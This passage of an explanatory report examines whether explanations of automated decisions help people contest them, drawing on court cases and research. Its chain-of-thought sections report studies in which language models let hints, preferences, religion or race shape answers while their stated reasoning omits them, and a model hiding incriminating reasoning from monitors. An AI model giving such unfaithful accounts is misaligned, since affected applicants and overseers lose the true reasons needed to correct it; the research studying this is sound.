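| Neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed the hint 819 times and never used such a word in its final answer. The method is crude, since it misses paraphrases and may count a word like "consistent" when it has nothing to do with the hint. But the difference is so large that a lender who keeps the reasoning probably has better evidence of what happened than the applicant who receives the letter.

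In practice, a model often gets its information from emails and records it retrieves, rather than from the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 downloadable models, including some of the largest recent ones, with cues about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a user was preparing for a county vote on resettling refugees, and the cue indicated the user's political views. The researchers checked whether the reasoning stated an intention to fit the answer to those views, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the views.

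All 15 models stated this intention less often when the cue was in a retrieved document than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as browsing history. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them state it more often. If Ana's bank statements and old emails influenced her refusal in this way, the reasoning might well not show it.

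### Whether an omission makes the reasons false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can fail the hint test because it is incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, so any short text about it has to leave things out. In cases that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In some settings this changed more than half of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

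The researchers also asked the models the same questions many times. With one small Google model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the hint was close to 90%. With hints in data tags or visual marks, more attempts barely raised that chance. The researchers conclude that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, but they don't claim that all such reasoning can be trusted.

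This is a good argument about how to study models, but it doesn't help an applicant much. Suppose the model refused Ana mainly because of her postcode, and the letter mentions only her debt. Her debt may have been a step in the model's reasoning, and another of 16 drafts might have mentioned the postcode, but she receives only one letter. An American lender is also not allowed to leave out a principal reason, so an incomplete explanation can be as bad for the lender as a false one.

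### Changing one thing about an applicant

Exam questions with planted hints are quite unlike loan applications. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a test much closer to real decisions, using seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model first suggested attributes that might matter, such as gender or writing style. For each attribute, the researchers made two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that respect, and asked the model being tested to decide on both. The effect of the attribute is

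$$\Delta=p_{+}-p_{-},$$

where $p_{+}$ is the approval rate with the attribute and $p_{-}$ the rate without it. They then read the stated reasons in the pairs where the decision changed. If the effect was statistically significant and no more than 30% of these reasons cited the attribute, they counted it as an unstated influence.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received the same loan application with and without a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one version and approved the other. In the rejection, it described the applicant's debt relative to income as an insurmountable problem, while in the approval, it said the applicant's other strengths outweighed the same debt. It didn't give religion as a reason in either response. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, only 12.4%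 of the responses cited religion.

The unstated effects ranged from about 1.5 to 6 points. All the gender effects favoured women and all the race effects favoured minorities, though Arcuschin and colleagues warn that other differences in the applications may have influenced the direction. Two of the models also approved loans 3 to 4 points more often when the application had a formal tone, which an applicant would be unlikely to guess from a letter about income and debt.

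To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to secretly favour certain attributes, and the test detected 85% of these biases. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the test never wrongly reported it as hidden. But the test can find only the attributes somebody thinks of trying, and the loan and admissions files were synthetic. An effect of 3.7 points means that religion made no difference to most applicants. To find out whether it mattered for one person, someone would have to rerun that person's file, preferably several times because the model's answers may vary.

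In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés and told them not to discriminate. This worked in simple tests, but when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The differences appeared even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models still gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions.

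A model's general statements about what should matter also aren't a reliable guide to how it decides. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) tested older models on immigration decisions. The models wrote that gender should not influence such decisions, but slightly preferred women when they had to choose between applicants.

A model's explanation can also overstate a factor's influence. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the effect each piece of information has on an answer with the effect the explanation implies. In one example, a Claude model's explanations mentioned people's social identities more often than the identities' effect on its answers warranted. An applicant who read such an explanation might suspect discrimination where there was none.

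### Unequal justifications

Models may treat people equally but explain the decisions unequally. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, from May 2026, looked for this in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. It wrote 80 pairs of scenarios that differed only in who the person was, usually in the name, and gave them to two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B), Claude Sonnet, Qwen3 32B and LLaMA 3.3 70B. That made 400 pairs of explanations, which it compared on eight measures. These are five of them:

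| Measure | Average difference within a pair | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of words | 29.9 | 0.46 |
| Number of distinct reasons | 3.7 | 0.77 |
| Tone, from −1 to +1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Hedging, such as "might" or "unclear" | 0.010 | 0.81 |
| Reading level, in school grades | 2.0 | 0.86 |

The study calls the last two effects large and finds all eight highly significant. But it ignores the direction of each difference, so a pair counts the same whichever person received the longer text. Any two texts differ a little, and these differences can't cancel out. The effect size is the average difference divided by its standard deviation. If names made no systematic difference and chance variation followed a bell curve, it would come to

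$$\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{1-2/\pi}}\approx 1.3,$$

which is higher than any of the study's figures. A fair test would also compare two names from the same group, to see how much explanations vary anyway, and the study didn't do this.

The comparisons that show which way a difference runs are more informative, but their results are much weaker. Of 25 such comparisons, four were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Women received explanations that were 17 words longer than men's on average and contained more reasons. Muslims received 1.5 fewer reasons than Christians, and the language was about half a school grade harder, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. It may be a real problem that deserves a larger study, but the evidence so far doesn't show that models generally explain decisions worse to minorities.

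The differences between models are harder to dismiss. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words with Qwen3 and 13 with LLaMA. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Even if this had nothing to do with either person's group, the person with the shorter explanation would have much less information to use.

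### When written reasoning is good evidence

The case for trusting a model's written reasoning is strongest when the model can't do the task without it. People can't multiply two long numbers without writing down the intermediate results, and if a model is in the same position, its notes must contain much of the calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and final outputs.

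It isn't always easy to tell when a model needs to write out its reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler text where the reasoning would normally go. On one task this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 46% to 57%, so the model had done useful work that no reader could see. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes research showing that models can also keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

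A decision like Ana's probably doesn't meet the condition. A capable model hardly needs several paragraphs to compare four factors with a lender's policy, so it could reach a decision first and then write reasons to fit it. Calculating a benefit from a long set of rules is more likely to meet the condition, because each step depends on the last and a caseworker can check every one. Even then, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, the reasoning a model needs may not include everything it used. The steps could be correct while something else in the file influenced a judgement about, say, whether the claimant's account was credible.

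A language model's stated reasons are useful for finding mistakes. If they cite a late payment that never happened, Ana can dispute the error. But a lender that must state the factors it actually used can't just forward what the model wrote. It would have to change the factors in her file one at a time, rerun the model several times, and compare the results with the stated reasons. It would usually be simpler and safer to let a scorecard make the decision and use the language model only to word the letter.

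### Looking inside the model

A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can test these numbers for influences that the model's stated reasons leave out. Karvonen and Marks averaged the numbers for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the difference as the direction that represents race. While the model assessed a new candidate, they moved its numbers along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups, and did the same for gender. The differences in interview rates then usually fell below 1 percentage point and were always below 2.5. This is good evidence that the model's representation of race and gender had helped cause the differences, whatever reasons it gave.

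An influence can also be present inside a model without affecting its ordinary decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a Google model, Gemma 3, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names typical of Black or White Americans. It treated the two groups equally, but its internal numbers differed more and more from layer to layer. The researchers then added this average difference $\mu$ back into the model's numbers $h$ at a single layer:

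$$\tilde h = h \pm \alpha\mu.$$

At sensitive layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions in some tests. Pushing applications with White names towards the average for those with Black names had a strong effect, while the opposite push had a much weaker one. In another model, the pattern was the other way round.

This shows that the model contained something that could become harmful, but not that race influenced the ordinary decisions, because the multiplier $\alpha$ went up to 40. An accurate explanation of those decisions might properly leave race out. The researchers confirmed the danger by producing biased decisions with carefully chosen prompts that never asked for bias, and by retraining a very small part of the model. A lender that tested only the original outputs would have missed it.

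These methods are much better at testing a suspected reason for a refusal than at finding the reasons from scratch. Both pairs of researchers started by asking about race. Tripathy and Buckmann used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to try to break the internal difference down into components that people can name, but they couldn't trace it to specific ones. Nobody could yet use their method to give Ana a complete list of what counted against her. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a lender that rents a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have.

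## How explanations are used in appeals and reviews

To get a refusal changed, Ana needs to find one error and show it to someone who can change the decision. She doesn't need a complete list of what counted against her. Contestability means being able to do this in practice. It depends on what the lender tells her, who hears the appeal, and what that person is allowed to do.

### Ana's appeal

Suppose Ana has repaid a car loan, but her file still shows 4,000 outstanding. She earns 25,000 a year and has 6,000 of other debts. The lender therefore calculated her debt relative to income as

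$$\frac{6{,}000+4{,}000}{25{,}000}=40\%, \qquad\text{when it should have been}\qquad \frac{6{,}000}{25{,}000}=24\%.$$

On the lender's points table, 40% earns 45 points and 24% earns 65. Her correct total is 80 + 65 + 20 + 35 = 200, which passes.

A refused loan applicant whose recorded debts contain an error first has to learn that a scorecard made the decision. Otherwise she might assume that a loan officer disliked her plans for the money. A notice that gives "length of credit history" and "debt relative to income" as the reasons is accurate, but it doesn't reveal the error, because she does have debts and the reason sounds right. Seeing her 45 points out of 80 wouldn't reveal it either. If the notice lists "car loan, 4,000 outstanding", she will see the mistake at once.

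She also has to show that the mistake changed the decision. If the car loan had taken only 10 points off her score, correcting her file would raise it to 190, and the lender could still refuse her. So she needs the recorded values to find the error, and the points table and cut-off (or a new calculation by the lender) to prove that it changed the result.

A reviewer who only puts the same file through the scorecard again will get 180 and can report that the lender calculated the score correctly. Ana needs a reviewer who will compare her proof of repayment with the file and approve the loan if she is right. She also needs the source of the false entry to correct it. If the source is a credit bureau and it leaves the entry in place, the next lender may refuse her for the same reason.

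### Hearing about it too late

In Michigan, many people accused of benefit fraud didn't get to see their data. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect fraud. According to claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019, the program sent workers a questionnaire when their records didn't match an employer's, but the questionnaire didn't explain the suspicion. If a worker didn't answer within ten days, the program recorded fraud, and the agency could demand a penalty of four times the benefits in question. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their online accounts. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

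The agency later reviewed its own decisions and reported in 2017 that about 85% of some 40,000 fraud findings made by the program alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings with some human involvement. A simple explanation, such as "your employer reported wages for these weeks and you did not", would have let many people answer the accusation if it had reached them in time. Instead, lawsuits and the agency's review exposed the scale of the problem, and the state agreed in 2022 to a $20 million settlement.

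### Scores that nobody could check

Teachers in Houston knew perfectly well that a system was rating them. The city's school district used EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS, which compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with average progress across the state. The model then divided the teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

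$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{teacher's score}}{\text{standard error}}.$$

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas says the teachers could see general descriptions of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students linked to them, with the share of each student's teaching that the school district credited to them. They couldn't see the equations, the computer code or all the test results used in the comparison. Their expert had much more access to the code than any teacher did but still couldn't reproduce the scores, and the school district didn't check them.

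Finding a mistake might not have helped, because the district told teachers that correcting one teacher's information would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. The judge concluded that a teacher couldn't verify one score without the data behind all of them. Ana is better off in this respect, because her 200 points don't depend on anyone else's file.

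The Houston judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for retesting. Similarly, the judge thought that a general account of EVAAS was no substitute for checking a score. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district might then have to stop basing dismissals on them.

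In this pre-trial ruling, the judge let the claim of unfair procedure go ahead because the teachers had shown that neither they nor the district could tell whether a score was wrong. The ruling didn't establish that any particular score was wrong, and the judge threw out the teachers' other claims, including their argument that EVAAS was an irrational way to find good teachers. The Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", so the teachers could demand a way to check the calculation but not a better measure of teaching. The case never went to trial. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district agreed to stop using EVAAS and paid $237,000 of the union's legal fees.

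A year earlier, Eric Loomis had lost a similar argument in Wisconsin. The judge who sentenced him had seen his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest. One question before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* was whether the tool's secrecy stopped defendants from challenging its scientific validity. Loomis had his scores and could dispute the information about him, much of which he had supplied himself, but he couldn't see how the tool weighted that information, so he couldn't tell whether any of it counted too much or too little.

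The court allowed the use of COMPAS. According to the summary in Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the sentencing judge had said that the score only confirmed other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. The court required that sentencing judges receive written warnings about the tool in future. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that one warning concerns the tool's secrecy, and that the court noted Wisconsin hadn't tested it on its own population. The warnings may make judges more careful, but they don't give a defendant anything new to use in an appeal.

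The two cases differ mainly in how much the score counted. The Houston judge had the district's targets and dismissal letters as evidence that it counted a great deal. In Wisconsin, the main evidence that it counted for little was the sentencing judge's statement. People often misjudge what influenced them, so that statement seems a weak reason to deny a defendant the means to check a score.

### A readable formula that didn't help

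Idaho's formula for home care was as easy to read as Ana's scorecard. The state sets a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor ticks boxes on a form about needs such as feeding and mobility, then enters the answers into a program that adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman, K.C., the program started with \$24,476.75, subtracted \$3,190.68 because of her age, and added \$8,881.87 because of her living situation. The state attached this calculation to her budget notice.

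When Idaho cut people's budgets in 2011, it first called its reasons trade secrets, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants. A federal court blocked the cuts because the notices didn't explain them, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The participants could see how the program had calculated their new budgets, but they wanted to know why the amounts were lower than the year before. To explain that, the state had to tell them which answers had changed and what evidence the assessor had for changing them.

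The state's third version of the notice was nearly adequate. It had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge Lynn Winmill rejected this notice too, using the example of a man whose assessor records that he now dresses himself better. He can dispute what the assessor saw herself, but if she relied on someone else's comments and only ticked the box, he doesn't know whose claim he has to answer. The judge suggested requiring assessors who verified a change to write down how they did so.

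Participants also needed the booklet in which the assessor had scored their abilities. They could look at it but not copy it or use it at a hearing, because the publisher held the copyright and feared losing sales. The assessor transferred scores from more than a dozen pages to worksheets by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The judge didn't see how anyone could prove a mistake in a booklet that the state kept out of the hearing. He ordered the state to plan for the booklet's use at hearings, and suggested showing only the relevant pages under a confidentiality order.

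Defects in the explanations stopped the cuts in this case, but Judge Winmill also found that the program itself was too unreliable to be lawful. The state had started with 3,512 records and could use only 733 of them to build it. Officials estimated that up to 15% of participants might need more than the program gave them, but nobody had checked how many budgets were too low. Participants could not have learned this from any notice. Their lawyers learned it by investigating how the state had built the program, and the judge awarded the lawyers \$400,234 for four years' work on the case.

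### When a human has already reviewed the decision

Organisations often answer a challenge by saying that a human made the decision. When drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts for fraud, it claimed that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but only because the drivers hadn't disputed it, and Dutch courts treat undisputed statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

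In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that the court found no examples of the risk team talking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent. The court held that Uber hadn't shown that human involvement in the decisions was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

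In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on three linked rulings about Uber and the ride company Ola, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting drivers' right to an explanation to decisions made solely by automated means. For qualifying decisions, the companies had to disclose the factors and their relative weights in general terms, with enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. In the fraud case, Uber also had to give drivers the data behind the decision so that they could check it. The companies couldn't use trade secrets to justify withholding everything, since they could disclose part of the information.

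The European data protection authorities' guidelines, which Metikoš also cites, require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In Idaho, a manager reviewed each complaint first. She could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it. No law or regulation defined that phrase, so she used her own judgement, and people who lost didn't learn why. The next reviewer, a hearing officer, could send a case back but couldn't change a budget. Judge Winmill ordered the state to define the standard and held that it must give reasons when it turned someone down.

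Reviewers can have full authority and still not be independent of the score. The Houston teachers alleged that the district pressed supervisors to make their classroom ratings match EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the teachers were right, a poor classroom rating would have looked like independent confirmation of a low EVAAS score when it had only been made to match. Supervisors who expected trouble for disagreeing with the score would have matched it even without instructions.

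A reviewer's reversal rate doesn't show how independent the reviewer is. Let $w$ be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, $h$ the chance that the reviewer reverses a wrong one, and $k$ the chance that the reviewer reverses a right one. The share of appeals that succeed is

$$r=wh+(1-w)k.$$

Suppose 20 of 100 appealed decisions are wrong. A careful reviewer who corrects 18 of them and leaves the rest alone has a reversal rate of 18%. A reviewer who reverses 18 decisions at random has the same rate but corrects fewer than four of the mistakes on average. An evaluator can tell the two reviewers apart only by checking their rulings on cases where the right answer is known from other evidence.

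### Insurers' denials of care

In a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth, the two sides disagree about whether humans or a program made coverage decisions. Patients sued in 2023, alleging that the company used a program called nH Predict to refuse care after hospital stays. They had Medicare Advantage, private insurance that the government funds mainly for people over 65. A UnitedHealth spokesperson has said the tool isn't used to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

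The patients' surviving claims are that the company broke the terms of its own insurance documents, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). These claims don't rest on a right to an explanation, but they have given the patients access to far more than any explanation law would. In September 2025, the court refused to limit the first stage of disclosure to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. In March 2026, it ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool, its policies on such claims since 2017, and records of its internal AI review board. The order also covers performance reviews and pay records for the medical directors and care coordinators, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

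The pay records could be especially useful. If the company rewarded staff for following the program's predictions, that would be good evidence that their reviews weren't independent, which no attribution or counterfactual explanation could reveal. The court hasn't yet decided who made the denials. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 October 2026 to identify their experts. Three years after they sued, the main evidence about the program was still to come, and a lawsuit that takes this long is far too slow for someone who needs nursing care this month.

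### What happens after a win

People sometimes win for reasons that have little to do with how the system treated them. In Arkansas, disabled people on low incomes alleged that a switch from nurses' assessments to an algorithm had cut their hours of home care by 43% on average. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favour, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018, a judge barred the state from using the algorithm because the state hadn't given the public proper notice of the rule that introduced it. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the notice hadn't mentioned the nature and significance of the change.

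This was a failure to explain the rule to the public before it took effect, rather than to any one person afterwards, and the remedy was correspondingly weak. The state adopted an emergency rule within the week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The supreme court later accepted, by five votes to two, that this complied with the judge's order. The state could therefore keep using the same formula, and people whose hours were too low got no more hours despite winning the case.

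The Idaho participants won on much broader grounds but have also waited a long time. Their 2016 settlement required a new system. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still hasn't introduced a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official, to speed up the work. This account comes from the participants' lawyers, but the appointment suggests that the court was dissatisfied too.

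Uber drivers who had won the right to an explanation had to return to court to get it. In October 2023, a Dutch court found that Uber hadn't given two of them proper information about their dismissals. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. Daily penalties directly address the problem CK had in Vienna, where the city wouldn't enforce the judgment against the credit agency.

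A regulator can act without each driver having to prove an accusation false. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, says that humans played no part in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and plans to appeal. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine doesn't compensate drivers, and a group that helped the French drivers is preparing a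 claim for damages.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Most people who could appeal don't. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones they appealed. The share of all refusals that ended in a reversal was therefore

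$$0.117\times 0.817\approx 9.6\%.$$

These figures cover refusals by both humans and programs. They show that an appeal is well worth making, but not that four in five refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and often send new medical evidence with their appeal.

People often confuse these two rates when discussing nH Predict. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports the patients' allegation that more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. Social media posts turned this into a claim that the AI has a 90% error rate (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Even if the allegation is true, it covers only the denials that people appealed. The error rate among the other denials could be much lower, but nobody outside the company has a good way to find out.

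Before Idaho abolished human review of the program's budgets, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. Some reviewers may have been generous, so not all of the increases necessarily corrected errors. But a program whose results humans change this often needs checking, and the state had removed one of its main ways to notice mistakes.

It is much harder to tell whether better explanations lead more people to appeal or help them win, because none of these disputes compares similar people who received different letters. The Idaho evidence suggests that a letter alone would make little difference for some people. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and one service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice. Preparing an appeal took many hours, the hearing alone usually took two to four, and the state didn't pay anyone specifically to help.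 Judge Winmill therefore ordered the state to plan how every participant would have a competent helper before it confirmed a cut.

For someone like Ana, who can read a letter and has proof of repayment, the explanation probably matters more. Showing her the recorded car loan would lead her to appeal a refusal she might otherwise have accepted, and she should win. Showing applicants their records might also reduce hopeless appeals, because people who could see that their files were correct would have less reason to dispute them. A lender could test both predictions by sending different letters to similar applicants and counting the appeals and corrections.

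### Explanations, appeals and perceived fairness

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) measured how fair 267 people thought a loan decision was, varying whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system, and whether the applicant could contest the result. Explanations improved people's view of how well the lender had informed the applicant, and the chance to contest improved their view of the procedure. Both views contributed to how fair they thought the decision was overall, so the study doesn't support replacing explanations with a chance to contest, or the reverse. It found no evidence that human oversight by itself had an effect.

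That last result doesn't contradict *What's the Appeal?* (2022), in which Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between different ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a quick answer and a chance to take part, and they thought the fairest option was a human review in which they could take part. A human who listens to the person appealing is quite different from one who watches over a system, and the Uber drivers had, at most, someone watching over the system.

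Neither experiment tested whether the reviews would have corrected mistakes. Participants in such studies judge a procedure from its description. Ana might think well of a lender that promised her a human review, but change her mind when she learned that the reviewer had only run the same file through the scorecard again.

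## Whether explanations help people judge when to trust a system

A reviewer who reopens Ana's file needs some way to tell when the system is likely to be wrong, and so does a loan officer who sees the refusal before it goes out. In studies using house prices, mazes, brain scans and trivia questions, explanations have mostly helped with this less than people hoped. The hope was that an officer could check the case if the stated reasons looked odd and move on if they looked sound.

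### Trust, reliance and two kinds of mistake

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the behaviour of following its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust much. Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand. Suppose a lender's model works well for applicants who are employees and badly for those who are self-employed. A loan officer who trusts it equally for both groups has poorly calibrated trust, even if their level of trust matches the model's average accuracy.

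Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers measure both as rates:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong answers the person follows}}{\text{all wrong answers}},\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right answers the person rejects}}{\text{all right answers}}.$$

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user sees its answers without explanations, then sees its answers to 100 similar questions with explanations.

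| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers followed | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 2.5% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

There are only two possible answers, so a user who rejects a wrong one gives the right one. The user's accuracy is 80% both with and without explanations, the same as if they had accepted every answer unread. Anyone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations made no difference. But if these are loan applicants, the user corrected the decision for 8 of the 20 people the system got wrong without explanations, and for only 2 with them.

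If the system is right with probability $a$, and $u$ and $o$ are the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, the user's accuracy is

$$a(1-u)+(1-a)(1-o).$$

When a system is right 80% of the time ($a=0.8$), cutting under-reliance by one percentage point makes up for four more points of over-reliance, and at 95% ($a=0.95$) it makes up for nineteen. An organisation that judges explanations by average accuracy alone may therefore tolerate more over-reliance as its systems improve.

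These rates don't show whether the system influenced anyone, because an officer who accepts a wrong refusal might have refused the applicant anyway. Researchers can find out by asking people for their own answer before showing them the system's, as 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, did this with 108 people who answered questions about meals for diabetes. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer gave it up in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer corrected it in 200 of 481 cases (42%).

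Asking people to answer before they see the system's output may reduce the over-reliance that the researchers want to measure, because it makes people think about the case first. A loan officer who sees the score on opening the file is not prompted to do that.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people it was helping. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even a misleading explanation.

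Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or passages that supported the answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers had prepared.

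On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, higher than either alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which wasn't significantly different, and explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either. But on the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the invented example.

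The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could get these reviews right without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried presenting the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but they still had to find better ones, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

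The AI in this study was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones, which limits what its 84% accuracy can show about today's systems. The logic questions are still relevant because people wrote the explanations for them, giving a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Current language models can easily do the same. In the earlier experiment, they justified opposite decisions about the same person.

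### Readable models and unusual cases

People might do better if they could see the model itself, as Rudin recommends for important decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. People estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a simple model that added up an amount for each factor. The researchers varied whether the model used two factors or eight, and whether participants could see how much each factor counted or saw only a black box. The predictions were the same for nearly every flat, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

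People who saw the readable two-factor model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-factor black box. But they didn't follow it any more closely, even though on ordinary flats people in every group would, on average, have done better by accepting the model's price.

The researchers then included flats with odd layouts. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were, so it put far too high a price on a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the \$350,000 stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw only a black box, even though seeing the figure should have made the error easier to spot. A second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result.

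The researchers' best explanation is that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out the flat's unusual layout, and the readable model's disadvantage almost disappeared.

This doesn't refute Rudin's case for readable models, since experts with enough time can still find dangerous rules in them, like the one about asthma in the pneumonia project. But a caseworker with a few minutes for each file may need a warning that the case is unusual more than a full view of the formula.

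### Whether the person could beat the system

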